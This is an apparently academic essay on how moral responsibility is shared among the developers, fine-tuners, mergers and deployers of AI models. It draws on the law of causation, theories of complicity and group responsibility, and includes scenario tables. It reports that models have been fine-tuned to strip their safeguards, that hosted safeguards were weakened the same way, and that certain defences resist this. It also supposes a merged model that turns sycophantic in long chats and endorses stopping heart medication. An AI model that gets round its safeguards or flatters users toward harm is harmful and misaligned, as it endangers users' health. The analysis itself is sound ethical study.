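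None of the later makers wanted anyone to get hurt, either, which matters for the best-known statement of the principle. Hart and Honoré hold that a later act normally relieves the earlier person of responsibility when it is "free, deliberate, and informed" and the later person intends to exploit the situation that the earlier one created. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, repeats one of their examples. A throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. Just as the flames are dying, B deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say that B caused the forest fire and A did not. But if B had believed the can held water, few people would say that A's cigarette had nothing to do with the fire, even though B still acted freely. The later makers are more like the B who believed the can held water.

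A Developer could reply that the Tuner was informed enough, since it had read the warning. How much a person must know for their choice to count as informed is hard to specify. In the English case of Field, a man who stood to inherit under another man's will secretly drugged him for months to make him doubt his sanity. He then encouraged the victim to drink large amounts of whisky, hoping it would kill him, and the victim died from the whisky combined with a sedative. The victim knew he was drinking whisky, but the trial judge told the jury that it could treat the gift of the whisky as a cause of death unless he had also known of the plan to kill him. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. *Novus Actus and Beyond* finds this reasoning strained and would rely on the months of manipulation instead.

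The Tuner knew that changes can weaken safeguards, so it was informed if being informed requires only a general idea of what one is doing. But if it requires knowing the fact that makes the act dangerous, none of the later makers was informed. The judges in Field required more than a general idea, and a Developer who relies on the looser standard would be excusing itself with a warning that contained nothing about the Tuner's own data.

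Hart and Honoré also allow some unintended events to break the causal link. As Lipton explains, the later event must be abnormal or part of an unlikely coincidence, and the earlier person must not have foreseen it. If A knocks B to the ground and a falling tree then kills B, A caused the bruises but not the death. The Developer would have to say that careless fine-tuning is like the falling tree. That is hard to argue when one family of models has more than 150,000 derivatives and developers publish weights so that other people can change them. Training a health model on wrong answers is less routine than fine-tuning in general, but it is a familiar kind of carelessness. A better defence, which doesn't depend on whether anyone else acted freely, is that the Developer released a safe model with an honest warning and did nothing careless itself.

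### Free acts that leave earlier people responsible

An earlier person sometimes remains responsible after a later person's free act, even when the later person is a criminal. In Stansbie v Troman, which Weinrib (2018) uses as an illustration, a decorator left a client's house unlocked while out buying wallpaper, and a thief ransacked it. The thief acted freely and meant to exploit the open door. The court still held the decorator liable, because the decorator had negligently failed to guard against "the very thing that in fact happened". CLIC's *Legal causation*, a guide to Hong Kong law, also lists a duty to protect against the later act among the factors courts consider.

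Hart and Honoré accept a related exception when the earlier person provides an opportunity that people commonly exploit. Lipton says that if someone leaves a car unlocked overnight in New York and it is stolen, the owner's foolishness is still a cause of the loss, despite the thief's choice. In another case, a defendant left a lift shaft open and unguarded, and a boy pretending to be the lift operator invited the plaintiff to step into it. But here Hart and Honoré thought the boy's trick broke the causal link between the open shaft and the injury. Lipton agrees that we would blame the boy and might excuse the defendant, but thinks we might still call the open shaft a cause of the injury.

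Lipton would replace part of their theory with the question of whether an act made the harm more likely. Suppose that a driver speeds for a while, slows down, and later collides with a lorry at a junction. The speeding was necessary for the crash, because without it the car would not have reached the junction at that moment. In Lipton's view, it still did not cause the crash, because it had not made a crash more likely. Similarly, publishing one more base model when equally capable and fragile ones are already available may not make misuse more likely, even if the misuser happens to pick the new one.

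The earlier person's fault must also be connected to the harm. *Novus Actus and Beyond* describes the British case of Hughes, in which an unlicensed and uninsured driver was driving carefully when an overtired driver, high on heroin, swerved into the car's path and died. The Supreme Court held that the unlicensed driver had not caused the death, because there was nothing to criticize in how the car was driven. By the same reasoning, a Developer that broke a promise to disclose its training data would have done wrong, but that wrong would not make it answerable for bad advice about heart medicine.

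The philosopher Joel Feinberg disputes the view that a free act starts a new causal chain. Feinberg argues that people often prompt one another to act, and that what matters is how strong a stimulus it took. If a slight, ordinary stimulus was enough, the explanation lies mostly in the person who acted. If it took an overwhelming stimulus, the act is partly attributable to whoever supplied it. Feinberg adds that the more predictable a person's reaction is, the less likely it is to break the causal link, even if the reaction is voluntary.

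*Novus Actus and Beyond* tests this on the case of Wallace, who threw acid over a sleeping former partner in order to disfigure him. The victim survived in constant pain. After doctors ruled out any improvement, he requested euthanasia in Belgium, where it is legal. His request was fully deliberate and informed, and so was the doctors' decision to grant it. On Feinberg's view, the death is still attributable to Wallace at least as much as to the victim, because only an extreme stimulus could have led him to choose it. The Court of Appeal allowed the jury to consider murder, but the jury convicted Wallace only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

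Feinberg considers how strongly an earlier act prompts a later one and how foreseeable the later act is. These considerations conflict when a developer publishes weights. Putting a file online does very little to prompt a crime, which suggests that a misuser's act is entirely the misuser's own. But some misuse is highly foreseeable, which suggests that the causal link between publication and harm remains. Feinberg treats both considerations as matters of degree, so the answer will vary with how foreseeable and how serious the misuse was.

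### Blame for what another person freely does

Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, goes further and argues that an earlier person can be fully to blame for a later person's free act. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. In one story Stringer shoots him, with an 80% chance of success. In the other, Stringer tells the violent Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered Omar's beloved, knowing that there is an 80% chance that Mouzone will die as a result. Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone and does so. Blomberg's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

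1. Stringer directly controls only his own decisions and body, which means his trigger finger in one story and his lips and tongue in the other.
2. If someone is to blame for an act because they intended and foresaw that it would probably have a certain result, and the result comes about in roughly that way, they are also to blame for the result.
3. Stringer intended and foresaw the killing in both stories, and it came about as he expected.
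4. So he is as much to blame for the killing when Omar carries it out as when he does it himself.

Omar is fully to blame too. As in Parfit's example of the two shooters, one person's guilt does not use up the other's.

Some philosophers object that nobody can cause another person's free act. Blomberg replies that this would make it hard to understand ordinary exchanges such as asking for directions and getting an answer. Others say that the causal link through Omar is too fragile, because he might have seen a police car outside Mouzone's house and gone home. Blomberg answers that some people react very predictably, and that a murderer who used a very complicated machine would still be responsible for the death even if the machine could easily have failed. The argument assumes that people can be to blame for results as well as for attempts. Someone who holds what Parfit called the Kantian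 View would reject that assumption, but would have no more reason to excuse Stringer in the second story than in the first, because he has the same aim in both.

In *Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility* (1985), Michael Zimmerman argues that another agent's intervention does not in itself reduce the earlier person's responsibility.

Stringer wanted a death, but the makers in the invented chain did not want anyone to come to harm. For cases like theirs, Blomberg makes a weaker claim, that a person who recklessly or negligently brings about someone else's wrongdoing can be responsible for it but less than fully to blame. In an example Blomberg takes from Holly Smith, a doctor carelessly fails to tell a colleague that the usual treatment for premature infants has a harmful side effect. The colleague uses it and a child suffers. Smith blames the first doctor for the harm, and Blomberg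 adds that the first doctor is also to blame for the colleague's use of the treatment. The Merger is in much the same position if it carelessly left the Tuner's medical model off its list of parents, because the Deployer then chose without information the Merger could have given it.

There is still a case for some limit on how far back responsibility goes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005), Honoré argues that people need to be able to regard some outcomes as distinctively theirs. Without a limit, a student's exam success would belong equally to the parents, the teachers and whoever paid the grant. The same limit would apply to credit for good results, so developers who publicise how many useful models other people have built on theirs cannot consistently disown every harm because somebody else chose it. Honoré also reports the criticisms that the tests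 for a later intervention are too vague to settle disputed cases, and that a test that helps explain why something happened may be the wrong one for deciding who should answer for it.

These cases show that a free and informed act does not always clear everyone before it. A later person's freedom can still help an earlier maker's defence, because a surprising choice by someone else is harder to foresee, and because the later person may have been better placed to prevent the harm.

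### Complicity

Even Williams held accomplices responsible, and upstream makers might be accomplices. Complicity is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. Williams and the legal scholar Sanford Kadish thought a criminal's free act breaks the causal link between the harm and everyone who contributed earlier, so the law needs a separate rule to reach people who aided or encouraged the crime. *Novus Actus and Beyond* holds that an accomplice's influence can be causal in a looser sense, and that the rules on complicity mainly adjust responsibility the accomplice already has.

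Philosophers disagree along similar lines about what makes someone complicit. Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) bases it on intentional participation. People are accountable for what others do when they knowingly take part in a common project, whether or not their own part makes a difference. Kutz's central example is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew's bombs mattered much to the outcome. John Gardner bases complicity on causal contribution. In a passage quoted by Blomberg, Gardner writes that each of us answers for our own actions, "and yet my actions include my actions of contributing to your actions".

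Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree. They ask how wrong the other person's act is, how much the helper contributed to it, what the helper knew or should have known, and how far the two shared a purpose. Sharing the purpose makes things worse, but a person can be complicit without it. Applied to three possible upstream people, their factors come out roughly like this:

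| Factor | The Developer in the invented chain | Someone who publishes a model tuned to drop its safeguards | Someone who gives such a model to a known fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the other person's act | Carelessness | Ranges from nothing wrong to serious crime | Fraud |
| Size of the contribution | Necessary, though other base models existed | Makes misuse easier, though similar models exist | Direct help |
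| Knowledge | That changes may weaken safeguards | That some users will want it for harm | Of this person's plan |
| Shared purpose | None | Usually none | Perhaps |

Complicity explains little about the invented chain, because nobody in it commits a deliberate wrong that the others could help with. The Developer didn't know about the Tuner's wrong answers and didn't want anyone to use them. On Kutz's account, there was no harmful project to take part in. On Gardner's, the Developer did contribute to what the Tuner did, but only by supplying a working model and a warning. The Merger comes closest to complicity if it deliberately left the Tuner's model off its list, knowing that a product builder would rely on the list.

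### Models tuned to drop their safeguards

Deliberate misuse is different, and models suited to it are easy to find. In a November 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, AI safeguards researcher Stephen Casper said he had searched Hugging Face and found about 7,000 models that people had fine-tuned explicitly to lack any safeguards (Casper, 2025). That is well under 1% of the models on the site. Because the figure comes from a word search, it probably includes repackaged copies of the same model and misses models whose makers did not advertise the change.

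Some of the harm is severe. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, which works against child sexual abuse material online. The foundation has observed that people who make such images with AI favour open models, which they can run on their own devices with little chance of moderation. That observation covers open models in general, so it doesn't show how much the models without safeguards add to the harm.

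A person who uses such a model to commit a crime makes the free, deliberate and informed choice that was missing from the invented chain. The people who published the model can therefore truthfully say that someone else chose the crime. But they are much more like the owner of the unlocked car than the Developer is, because they offer what a misuser is looking for and can expect some misuse. Many people who download such models may want nothing worse than dark fiction or fewer refusals, and the publisher's blame should depend on what the missing safeguards used to prevent. Publishing an image generator that will depict abused children is far more serious than publishing a chatbot that swears. This is difficult for Kutz's account, because a publisher who never meets the users hardly takes part in their projects. Lepora and Goodin's account fits better, because knowing that the help will reach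 wrongdoers counts against the publisher even without a shared aim.

The developer of the original model is one step further back. It built safeguards that a stranger deliberately removed. Whether that clears the developer depends partly on whether it could have made the safeguards harder to remove. Casper reports that leaving most material about biological hazards out of the training data made a model about ten times as resistant to later harmful fine-tuning as earlier methods applied after pretraining, which failed quickly. Casper calls the data result a proof of concept. A developer that ignores a precaution of this kind for its most dangerous subjects resembles the decorator who did not lock the door. For everyday misuse, such as writing a fraudulent email, there may be no comparable precaution, because a model that can write a good email can also write a good fraudulent one.

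### The general-purpose defence

Developers often reply that their tools have many uses and that they cannot answer for each one. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), argues that a model's creator cannot ensure that nobody will use it for harm, any more than the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor can. He says that if lawmakers made such creators liable, only big businesses with large legal teams could afford to make general-purpose tools. He would instead regulate high-risk uses in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice.

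Part of this argument is a prediction about the effects of liability law, and someone could accept that prediction and still think a careless developer is morally to blame. The moral part starts from the fact that no developer can guarantee harmless use, but most people ask only for reasonable care. For example, a calculator company that knew its product gave wrong answers when people multiplied drug doses would have to do something about it.

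Grimmelmann and Widder, in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, point out that it is not obvious why a technology's good uses should cancel its maker's responsibility for the bad ones. They argue that six factors explain when it is persuasive to defend a maker on the grounds that its technology is general-purpose, and they apply those factors to generative AI. Makers therefore have to argue this defence case by case.

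Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2019), in *On the Responsibility for Uses of Downstream Software*, offer a more detailed way to do that by distinguishing two ways of analysing a harm. A Fixed History analysis takes the earlier software as given and leaves out its makers, as we would leave out the maker of a canvas that somebody used for a threatening sign. A Chained History analysis traces responsibility through the earlier software to its makers. Five features of the software indicate which analysis fits. The last column applies them to the invented Developer's model.

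| Feature | Effect on the original developer's responsibility | The Developer's model |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the hardware | Less | Far from it |
| Risky or unpredictable | More | Hard to predict once others change it |
| Handles sensitive data | More | Yes, if it ends up discussing people's health |
| Developer controls or knows the later users | Less | No control after release |
| General purpose | Less | Yes |

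Four of the five features point towards tracing responsibility back to the Developer, and only generality points the other way. That count doesn't settle the matter, because the three authors insist that people must weigh the features against one another in each case. In a later paper, *On Using a Model for Downstream Responsibility*, Wolf, Grodzinsky and Miller acknowledge a difficulty with generality. Face-recognition software written for medicine can also serve the police. Its generality would seem to excuse its developers from responsibility for the police use, but its risks call for tracing responsibility back to them. The three authors leave that tension for further judgement, but conclude that developers of machine-learning software ought to bear some responsibility for its downstream use.

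They also think that responsibility fades as chains lengthen, because the final users and uses become harder to predict, and that at some point little or none may reach the first developer. This seems right about foresight but less convincing as a general rule for models that inherit weights. In the persona-subspace experiments, the patterns behind the misbehaviour were already present in the model the tuner started from, so a developer's work can matter as much in the fifth generation as in the first.

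### Whether responsibility follows control

A rival approach assigns responsibility according to who controlled which decision. Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, defends it in his 2026 essay *Responsibility follows control*. Someone who runs a fraudulent website on Drupal is responsible for the fraud, and the Drupal project isn't, because the site's owner controls its content. But when a researcher privately reports a security hole in Drupal, the project's team is responsible for how quickly site owners get a repair, because the team controls that. In the case of AI, the people who train a model are responsible for testing and release, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. Buytaert allows several of them to be responsible for one incident, just as a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can share responsibility if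 the customer then injures somebody.

This approach makes the Developer answerable for its testing and its warning, the Tuner for its data, the Merger for its list and the Deployer for the missing filter. A later maker's free choice doesn't clear the earlier makers, since each had its own chance to prevent the harm. It doesn't determine how careful each maker should have been, so it still needs a standard of care.

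Buytaert's view also seems to contradict Wolf and colleagues, who say that more control over future users means less responsibility for what they do. Their example resolves most of the conflict. A professor who writes a program demonstrating a hacking technique and shows it only to a class of security professionals has reduced the chance of harm, and so bears less responsibility for later misuse than one who carelessly posts it on a public website. Control reduces responsibility here because the professor has used it as a precaution, whereas Buytaert is concerned with people who have control and fail to use it. On both views, a developer that carefully restricts who can use its model bears less responsibility than one that could easily have restricted a dangerous model and did not.

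A developer could still exploit Buytaert's principle by giving up control on purpose, since it controls nothing that happens after it publishes its weights. Atkinson (2025) argues in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* that developers of open generative AI should meet the same legal and ethical standards as everyone else, with a narrow exception for genuine non-commercial research under strict conditions. Copying other people's work unlawfully or violating their privacy does not become acceptable because the result is free to download. Atkinson also criticises advocates of openness for giving too little weight to the risk of deliberate misuse, or for accepting it in exchange for knowledge.

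AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary from a few weeks earlier, takes the opposite view. Closed developers can more easily comply with uncertain liability rules because they keep control of their models. Open developers do not, and the commentary objects that several American states have tried to make them liable for what third parties do with their models. It would leave much of the protection to others, such as companies that filter prompts, banks that block suspicious payments and suppliers that control dangerous materials. It would accept restrictions on technology with no plausible lawful use and, if necessary, a requirement for outside evaluation of the most capable models before release.

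These positions conflict less than they appear to. Atkinson's strongest examples are things that open developers do themselves, such as training on pirated text, and openness does not excuse those. The commentary's strongest examples are things that strangers do later, and a developer cannot reasonably have a duty to supervise copies it cannot see. The actual disagreement is about the decision to publish, which the developer makes while it still has full control.

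### Release that nobody can reverse

If the Developer had kept its weights and sold fine-tuning as a hosted service, it could have screened the Tuner's health answers, tested the altered model and refused to run it. The Merger could not have taken part, because it would not have had the weights to average. In the invented table, the Tuner and the Deployer without the Merger produce 4 dangerous answers in a hundred instead of 20. If the Developer had received a complaint about the heart medicine, it could have switched the model off for every user the same day.

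A hosted provider therefore gets little protection from its customers' free choices, because its own computers still produce each answer after the customer has chosen. How closely it must monitor use depends on its continuing duties, but it can't claim that it had no control over the outcome.

A developer that has published its weights can truthfully say that it can no longer stop their misuse, but it gave up that control by publishing them. Blomberg's discussion of drunk drivers offers a comparison. A very drunk driver may have no real control over the car at the moment of the crash, but we still blame the driver because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, the developer may have to answer for the decision to publish. However, getting drunk before driving is wrong whether or not anyone dies, while publishing a useful model may be right even though somebody will misuse it. If the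 release was reasonable given what the developer knew and could have found out, a bad result does not make it wrong in retrospect.

Publishing a model has benefits that hosting it cannot match. The AI Frontiers commentary stresses that a hospital can adapt an open model without sending its patients' data to the original developer, and that outsiders can look for hidden faults before they rely on the model. Hosting also does not fully protect a model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues weakened those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosts, by fine-tuning it.

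*Responsibility follows control* proposes a demanding test for when a government should forbid publication altogether. The government should have clear evidence that the release would make mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier than closed models and other existing tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition, but thought one eventually would. A developer could apply the same test without waiting for a government, and should probably decline to publish on weaker evidence than a government needs for a ban, because its decision restricts no one else.

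A developer can also release a model in stages and watch for problems, or keep part of the model on its own servers and release the rest. Casper describes both options and notes that models split this way still have unsolved problems with security, efficiency and competitiveness. A developer that releases in stages keeps some ability to respond to what later makers do, so it bears more responsibility if it continues after the early stages go badly.

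## Whether the chain is responsible as a group, and harm that is nobody's fault

Causation, knowledge and control are conditions for judging one maker at a time. People also blame whole groups, such as an oil company after a spill or a government after a scandal, without first working out which employee or minister was at fault. If the four makers of the companion app are responsible as a group, the injured user can blame the group even when each maker has a good excuse. Otherwise, some harms may be nobody's fault.

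### What makes a group an agent

List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that we can fairly hold something responsible only if it meets three conditions. It must be a moral agent, able to judge its choices right or wrong and to let those judgements guide it. It must also have the knowledge and the control that blame usually requires. Rocks are not agents, and most animals pursue goals without judging them right or wrong. Adults normally meet all three conditions, and List, building on earlier work with the philosopher Philip Pettit, argues that some organisations do too.

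A company is an agent in a basic sense because it has goals, holds information about its situation and acts on both. By this definition, even a thermostat is a simple agent. The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that talk of what a group believes or wants was only an indirect way of talking about its members. List replies that economists cannot explain firms' behaviour without treating them as agents, and that we normally accept something as real when a science cannot do without it. Whether a company is also a moral agent depends on how its founders and managers designed it. A board that asks whether a release would be wrong, and can stop it, gives the company a way to act on moral judgements.

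Control is the condition that critics doubt most. List and Pettit answer that explaining how a group controls its actions is no harder than explaining how a person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) calls this answer unsatisfying because it doesn't explain what group control is or whether it is possible.

Blaming companies also has a practical use when no individual's responsibility matches the harm. In 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the operator had very bad safety standards. But no court found such an individual, and without one, the company's general sloppiness could not count against it.

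A group can also make a decision that no member supports. List shows this with a court of three judges, and the same could happen in a company. Suppose the Tuner is a firm with three directors and a rule that it releases a model only if the training data are sound, the tests were thorough and the warnings are clear.

| | Data sound? | Tests thorough? | Warnings clear? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
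| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

If the directors vote on each question and follow the results, the firm releases a model that every director thinks it should hold back. Pettit concludes from cases like this that a group can be responsible when none of its members is. That seems too quick here, because any director could have stopped the release by voting no on one more question or by pointing out that nobody wanted it.

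List also allows that individuals may share the blame for what a company does. They may have carried out the decision, authorised it as directors or owners, or designed the organisation badly. But List denies that their blame must add up to the company's.

### Why the four makers are not such a group

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, French looks for three features in a group that can be responsible: a procedure for choosing what to do, enforced standards of conduct that are stricter for members than for everyone else, and defined roles that carry powers. French calls such a group a conglomerate and a mere collection of people an aggregate.

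The Tuner may be a conglomerate, but the four makers together are an aggregate. They have no meeting or vote at which they could have decided whether the companion app should exist. A licence is a weak shared standard, because makers of derivative models often replace it with a looser one and nobody reliably stops them. Nobody appointed the Merger to its role either, and "Merger" only describes what it did. French adds that some descriptions, such as "disbanded", can be true only of groups, and the four makers have no organisation to disband.

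They fail List's conditions too. They cannot use their scattered knowledge as a group, because the Deployer may never have heard of the Tuner. They do not even act jointly, as two people do when they carry a sofa, because they have no shared plan. List compares such collections to a crowd whose members happen to converge on a town centre and cause a stampede. If no pedestrian, police officer or council did anything wrong, nobody is responsible, and the crowd is not organized enough to be responsible itself.

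The answer to whether the makers are responsible as a group would change if they signed an agreement that set up a joint board with the power to inspect and withdraw models. They would then have a decision procedure, shared information and some control, which they don't get by using weights derived from the same original model.

### Strangers who ought to have organised

Virginia Held argued in 1970 that being disorganised doesn't always excuse a group. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* retells one of Held's examples, in which three pedestrians come upon a man trapped in a collapsed building and bleeding from the leg. He needs a tourniquet, but the three can't agree on what to do first or how to decide, so they do nothing. Held concludes that the three, as a collection, are responsible for failing to turn themselves into a group that could act.

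The encyclopedia presents this as puzzling, on the grounds that the injured man needed one sensible person to take charge, so each pedestrian is individually to blame and there is no reason to blame the collection as well. Stanley Bates questioned the example for a different reason, arguing that strangers who face the same emergency and can talk to one another are already related and are hardly a random collection.

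Held's reasoning narrows this disagreement. In a passage that List quotes, Held says that when an organised group is responsible, we cannot infer that any particular member is, but when a random collection is responsible, it seems we can infer that each person in it is. Held and the critics therefore blame the same three pedestrians. Held adds that each one's fault was not trying to get the others to act together. This fault is easy to overlook, since perhaps none of them could have freed the man alone.

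Held later wrote that the responsibility of such a gathering is distributed among its members. Radenovic (2024) calls that wording careless because people who calmly watch someone drown do not each carry a fraction of the responsibility.

Held's pedestrians could see the injured man and one another, so they knew that they had to act together. None of the four makers had a reason to gather the others when the Merger published its model, because nobody had been harmed yet. The Deployer was not yet involved, and the Tuner may not have known that anyone had merged its work.

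Once someone complains about the heart medicine, the Deployer can ask the Merger what is in the model, and the Merger can alert the Tuner. If all of them learn of the fault and each waits for another to act, they are in much the same position as the pedestrians. Held's argument would then support blaming them for harm to a second user, but it gives little reason to blame them for harm to the first.

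The argument might also apply to model makers in general, who could agree to record every parent of every model. But there are hundreds of thousands of them, and one person could make little difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joseph Metz answers a similar worry about global warming by saying we should look at what the group was able to do together. The encyclopedia adds that ability is only one of the conditions for blaming a group that did nothing.

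### Feinberg's four arrangements and the individualist objection

Joel Feinberg distinguished four ways in which a group might be collectively responsible. All four have a counterpart among model makers.

| Arrangement | Example | Counterpart among model makers |
|---|---|---|
| The whole group is liable for the fault of some members | A ship's crew loses its shore leave because a few sailors misbehaved | All four makers answer for the Tuner's wrong answers |
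| Everyone has the same fault, but only some people cause harm | Many people drive after drinking, and one of them hits someone | Many tuners skip a medical review, and one tuner's model ends up in a popular app |
| Every member's fault contributes to the harm | A looting mob | Unchecked answers, an incomplete list of parents and a missing filter combine |
| The group is at fault although no member is | Train passengers who could have overpowered a robber together | Four careful makers produce a dangerous app |

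Making everyone liable for one member's fault suits groups whose members depend on one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions clans in harsh country, who must stick together to survive. It calls the arrangement unsuitable for most modern societies, and it is certainly unsuitable for makers who share no profits and may not know one another's names. There can be other reasons to make several companies compensate a victim, but such a rule would not show that they were all to blame.

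The drivers are a category of people rather than a chain, and they raise the same question of luck as the two equally careless tuners whose models had different outcomes. According to the encyclopedia, the other drivers may, as people, be just as blameworthy as the driver who caused the accident, but only that driver is responsible for it.

If we leave out the Developer, which released a safe model with a warning, the invented chain comes closest to the arrangement in which every member's fault contributes to the harm. Feinberg and Larry May think each person's responsibility should then depend on how much that person contributed, though Feinberg admits this is hard to judge. Michael Zimmerman would hold every willing participant fully responsible. Like Parfit, he does not think anyone's responsibility shrinks when another person joins in. His view is difficult to apply in practice because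 the Tuner, the Merger and the Deployer were careless to different degrees, so full responsibility for all three need not mean equal blame.

The last arrangement, in which only the group is at fault, is the most contested. Feinberg's passengers were in one train carriage and could have rushed the robber together. Four careful makers in different places had no such chance to act together, and they do not form an agent that could itself be at fault.

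Individualists reject that arrangement for every group. In *Collective Responsibility*, Lewis (1948) called collective responsibility "barbarous" and considered it especially certain that nobody can be morally responsible for another person's conduct. R. S. Downie argued that groups have no moral faults because only individuals can make morally faulty decisions. Their objection is convincing for the chain, which makes no decisions of its own, but less convincing for a company whose procedures produce decisions and can improve or get worse while its staff change. List concedes to the individualists that disliking cases in which nobody is responsible does not prove that groups are responsible, because such cases may simply be an unfortunate fact about morality.

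### Many hands and responsibility voids

Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980. Writing about government, Thompson thought it "difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible" for political outcomes. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s, listing it as one of several barriers to accountability, along with the habits of treating software errors as inevitable and blaming the computer. Ibo van de Poel and colleagues later defined the problem more narrowly, as arising when a collective is responsible for an outcome but none of its individual members is.

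Thompson's wording covers two difficulties that need different remedies. Investigators may be unable to find out who did what, which better records and tools for tracing a model's parents would help to solve. Or they may know everything that happened and still find that no one meets the conditions for responsibility. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, call an outcome of the latter kind a responsibility void. They use three conditions for an individual's responsibility:

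- Agency: the person can plan, act intentionally and tell right from wrong. A sleepwalker who makes a mess does not meet this condition.
- Causal relevance: the person's conduct was a cause of the outcome, by the NESS test.
- Avoidance: the person had a reasonable alternative that made contributing to the outcome less likely. A bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by risking death had no such alternative.

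One example of a responsibility void, a bad outcome for which nobody is responsible, involves two friends who arranged to meet but forgot to say where. Each is equally likely to go to Grand Central Station or Café Central, and they choose different places. Either choice gave each friend a one-half chance of missing the other, so neither had a better option and neither is responsible for missing the other. If one friend had known that the other went to the station seven times in ten, going to the café would have meant a 70% chance of missing the other instead of 30%, and that friend would have been responsible for choosing the café. Whether there is a void therefore depends on what people had reason to believe, even when their actions stay the same.

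Braham and van Hees also disagree with Pettit about decisions like the one made by the Tuner's three directors. They argue that such a decision leaves a responsibility void only if a moral rule forbids directors from voting against their own opinion to stop a release.

Braham and van Hees's main result concerns how to design institutions that never produce voids. They call responsibility fragmented when someone is responsible for some features of an outcome but not others. Suppose a hiring committee is split between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. Ben and Alice work in the same field and Charlie in another. A member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the post going to someone in that field, but not for its going to a man. A member who voted for Charlie is responsible for its going to a man, but not for the field. The chair is responsible for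 the whole outcome.

They prove that if an arrangement never produces voids and never fragments responsibility, one person in it must be able to force any outcome. People rarely want such a dictator or can have one, so they usually have to accept voids or fragmentation. The proof shows only that one or the other must occur in some possible case, not in every case.

Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation, which in a chain of model makers roughly means holding each maker answerable for the decisions it controlled. The drawback is that the makers can argue about whose part was worse, and an injured user gets several partial answers about who is to blame.

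### A chain in which everyone is careful

The invented chain is not a good example of a responsibility void, because none of its later makers was especially careful. A better example would be a version in which everyone acts well.

Suppose the Developer fine-tunes copies of its model on faulty answers before release and publishes the results with its warning. Two doctors check every answer the Tuner trains on, and the Tuner tests its model on many subjects besides health. The Merger lists both parent models and repeats the tests. The Deployer reads all the documentation, keeps its filter on, asks the finished app 5,000 health questions and gets no dangerous answers.

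The merged model nevertheless has a fault that appears only in long conversations. After about eighty friendly messages, the role-play training makes it agree with whatever the user seems to want. A user complains that heart tablets cause tiredness and wonders about stopping them, and the app replies that this sounds like a good idea. The filter checks one message at a time and does not flag this one. Nobody has reported such a fault in a merged model before.

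All four makers meet the agency condition, and each one's step helped cause the advice. The avoidance condition is harder to judge. A test with long conversations would have revealed the fault, but the makers did not know they needed one. Braham and van Hees describe "epistemic voids", in which everyone justifiably but falsely believes there is no chance of the harm, so no alternative seems to reduce it. If the four makers were justified in ruling out this particular fault, they produced such a void.

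But nobody who publishes a language model can reasonably believe that it has no chance of giving a dangerous answer, and every maker could have reduced that chance by not publishing. In their proof, Braham and van Hees assume for simplicity that all available alternatives are reasonable, and on that assumption all four makers would be responsible. Without it, their responsibility depends on whether we can expect people to withhold a useful model because of a small risk that they have tried hard to find. For the Developer, the Tuner and the Merger, this seems too much to ask.

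The Deployer is harder to clear of blame because it had a cheaper alternative, which was to make its artificial friend refuse to discuss medicines. To excuse it, we have to assume that many users cannot easily see a doctor and that the app's health answers usually help them. A chain in which nobody is to blame is therefore possible, but it requires so many favourable assumptions that a company should not expect people to believe it is part of one without evidence. The excuse also ends once the Deployer learns about the first user, because it is then no longer justified in ignoring long conversations.

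A step can look innocent only because we judge it in isolation. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) discuss herders whose animals together destroy a shared pasture, although grazing one cow is not wrong in itself. They suggest that the value of an act may depend on what else exists. Training a model to play characters is harmless when people use it only for play, but less so once tuners commonly merge such models with medical ones. A role-play tuner who knows this has a reason to add a warning, even though the model itself has not changed.

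### Whether the machine creates the gap

In a 2004 paper, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create responsibility gaps, in which people want someone to be responsible but no one fairly can be. We normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible because that person can control it. But when a machine changes its own rules through experience, nobody can predict its behaviour well enough to control it.

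Matthias and Thompson describe different obstacles, which we can separate by supposing that a single engineer performs all four steps with the same care. If someone is then to blame for the harm, the earlier difficulty was due to many hands. In the original chain, this change makes it much easier to assign blame, because the engineer would know that nobody had checked the medical answers and that they were now part of a companion app. In the careful chain, it makes no difference, because the engineer would run the same tests and be equally surprised by the long conversations.

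In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that the AI responsibility gap is never a separate problem. If only individuals can be responsible, it reduces to the problem of many hands. If we drop that restriction, we have to accept that collectives can be responsible, and the problem becomes one of collective agency. Which problem we face depends on how we understand the agency of AI systems.

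This fits the original chain well. The single engineer is a difficulty for the argument, because one person is not a collective. A defender could include the people whose data and tools every engineer depends on, but that doesn't explain the surprise, since none of them could have predicted it either. The engineer's case may be better explained as an ordinary accident, like the first appearance of a rare side effect of a carefully tested drug. If so, AI adds nothing new in principle, although it may produce such accidents more often.

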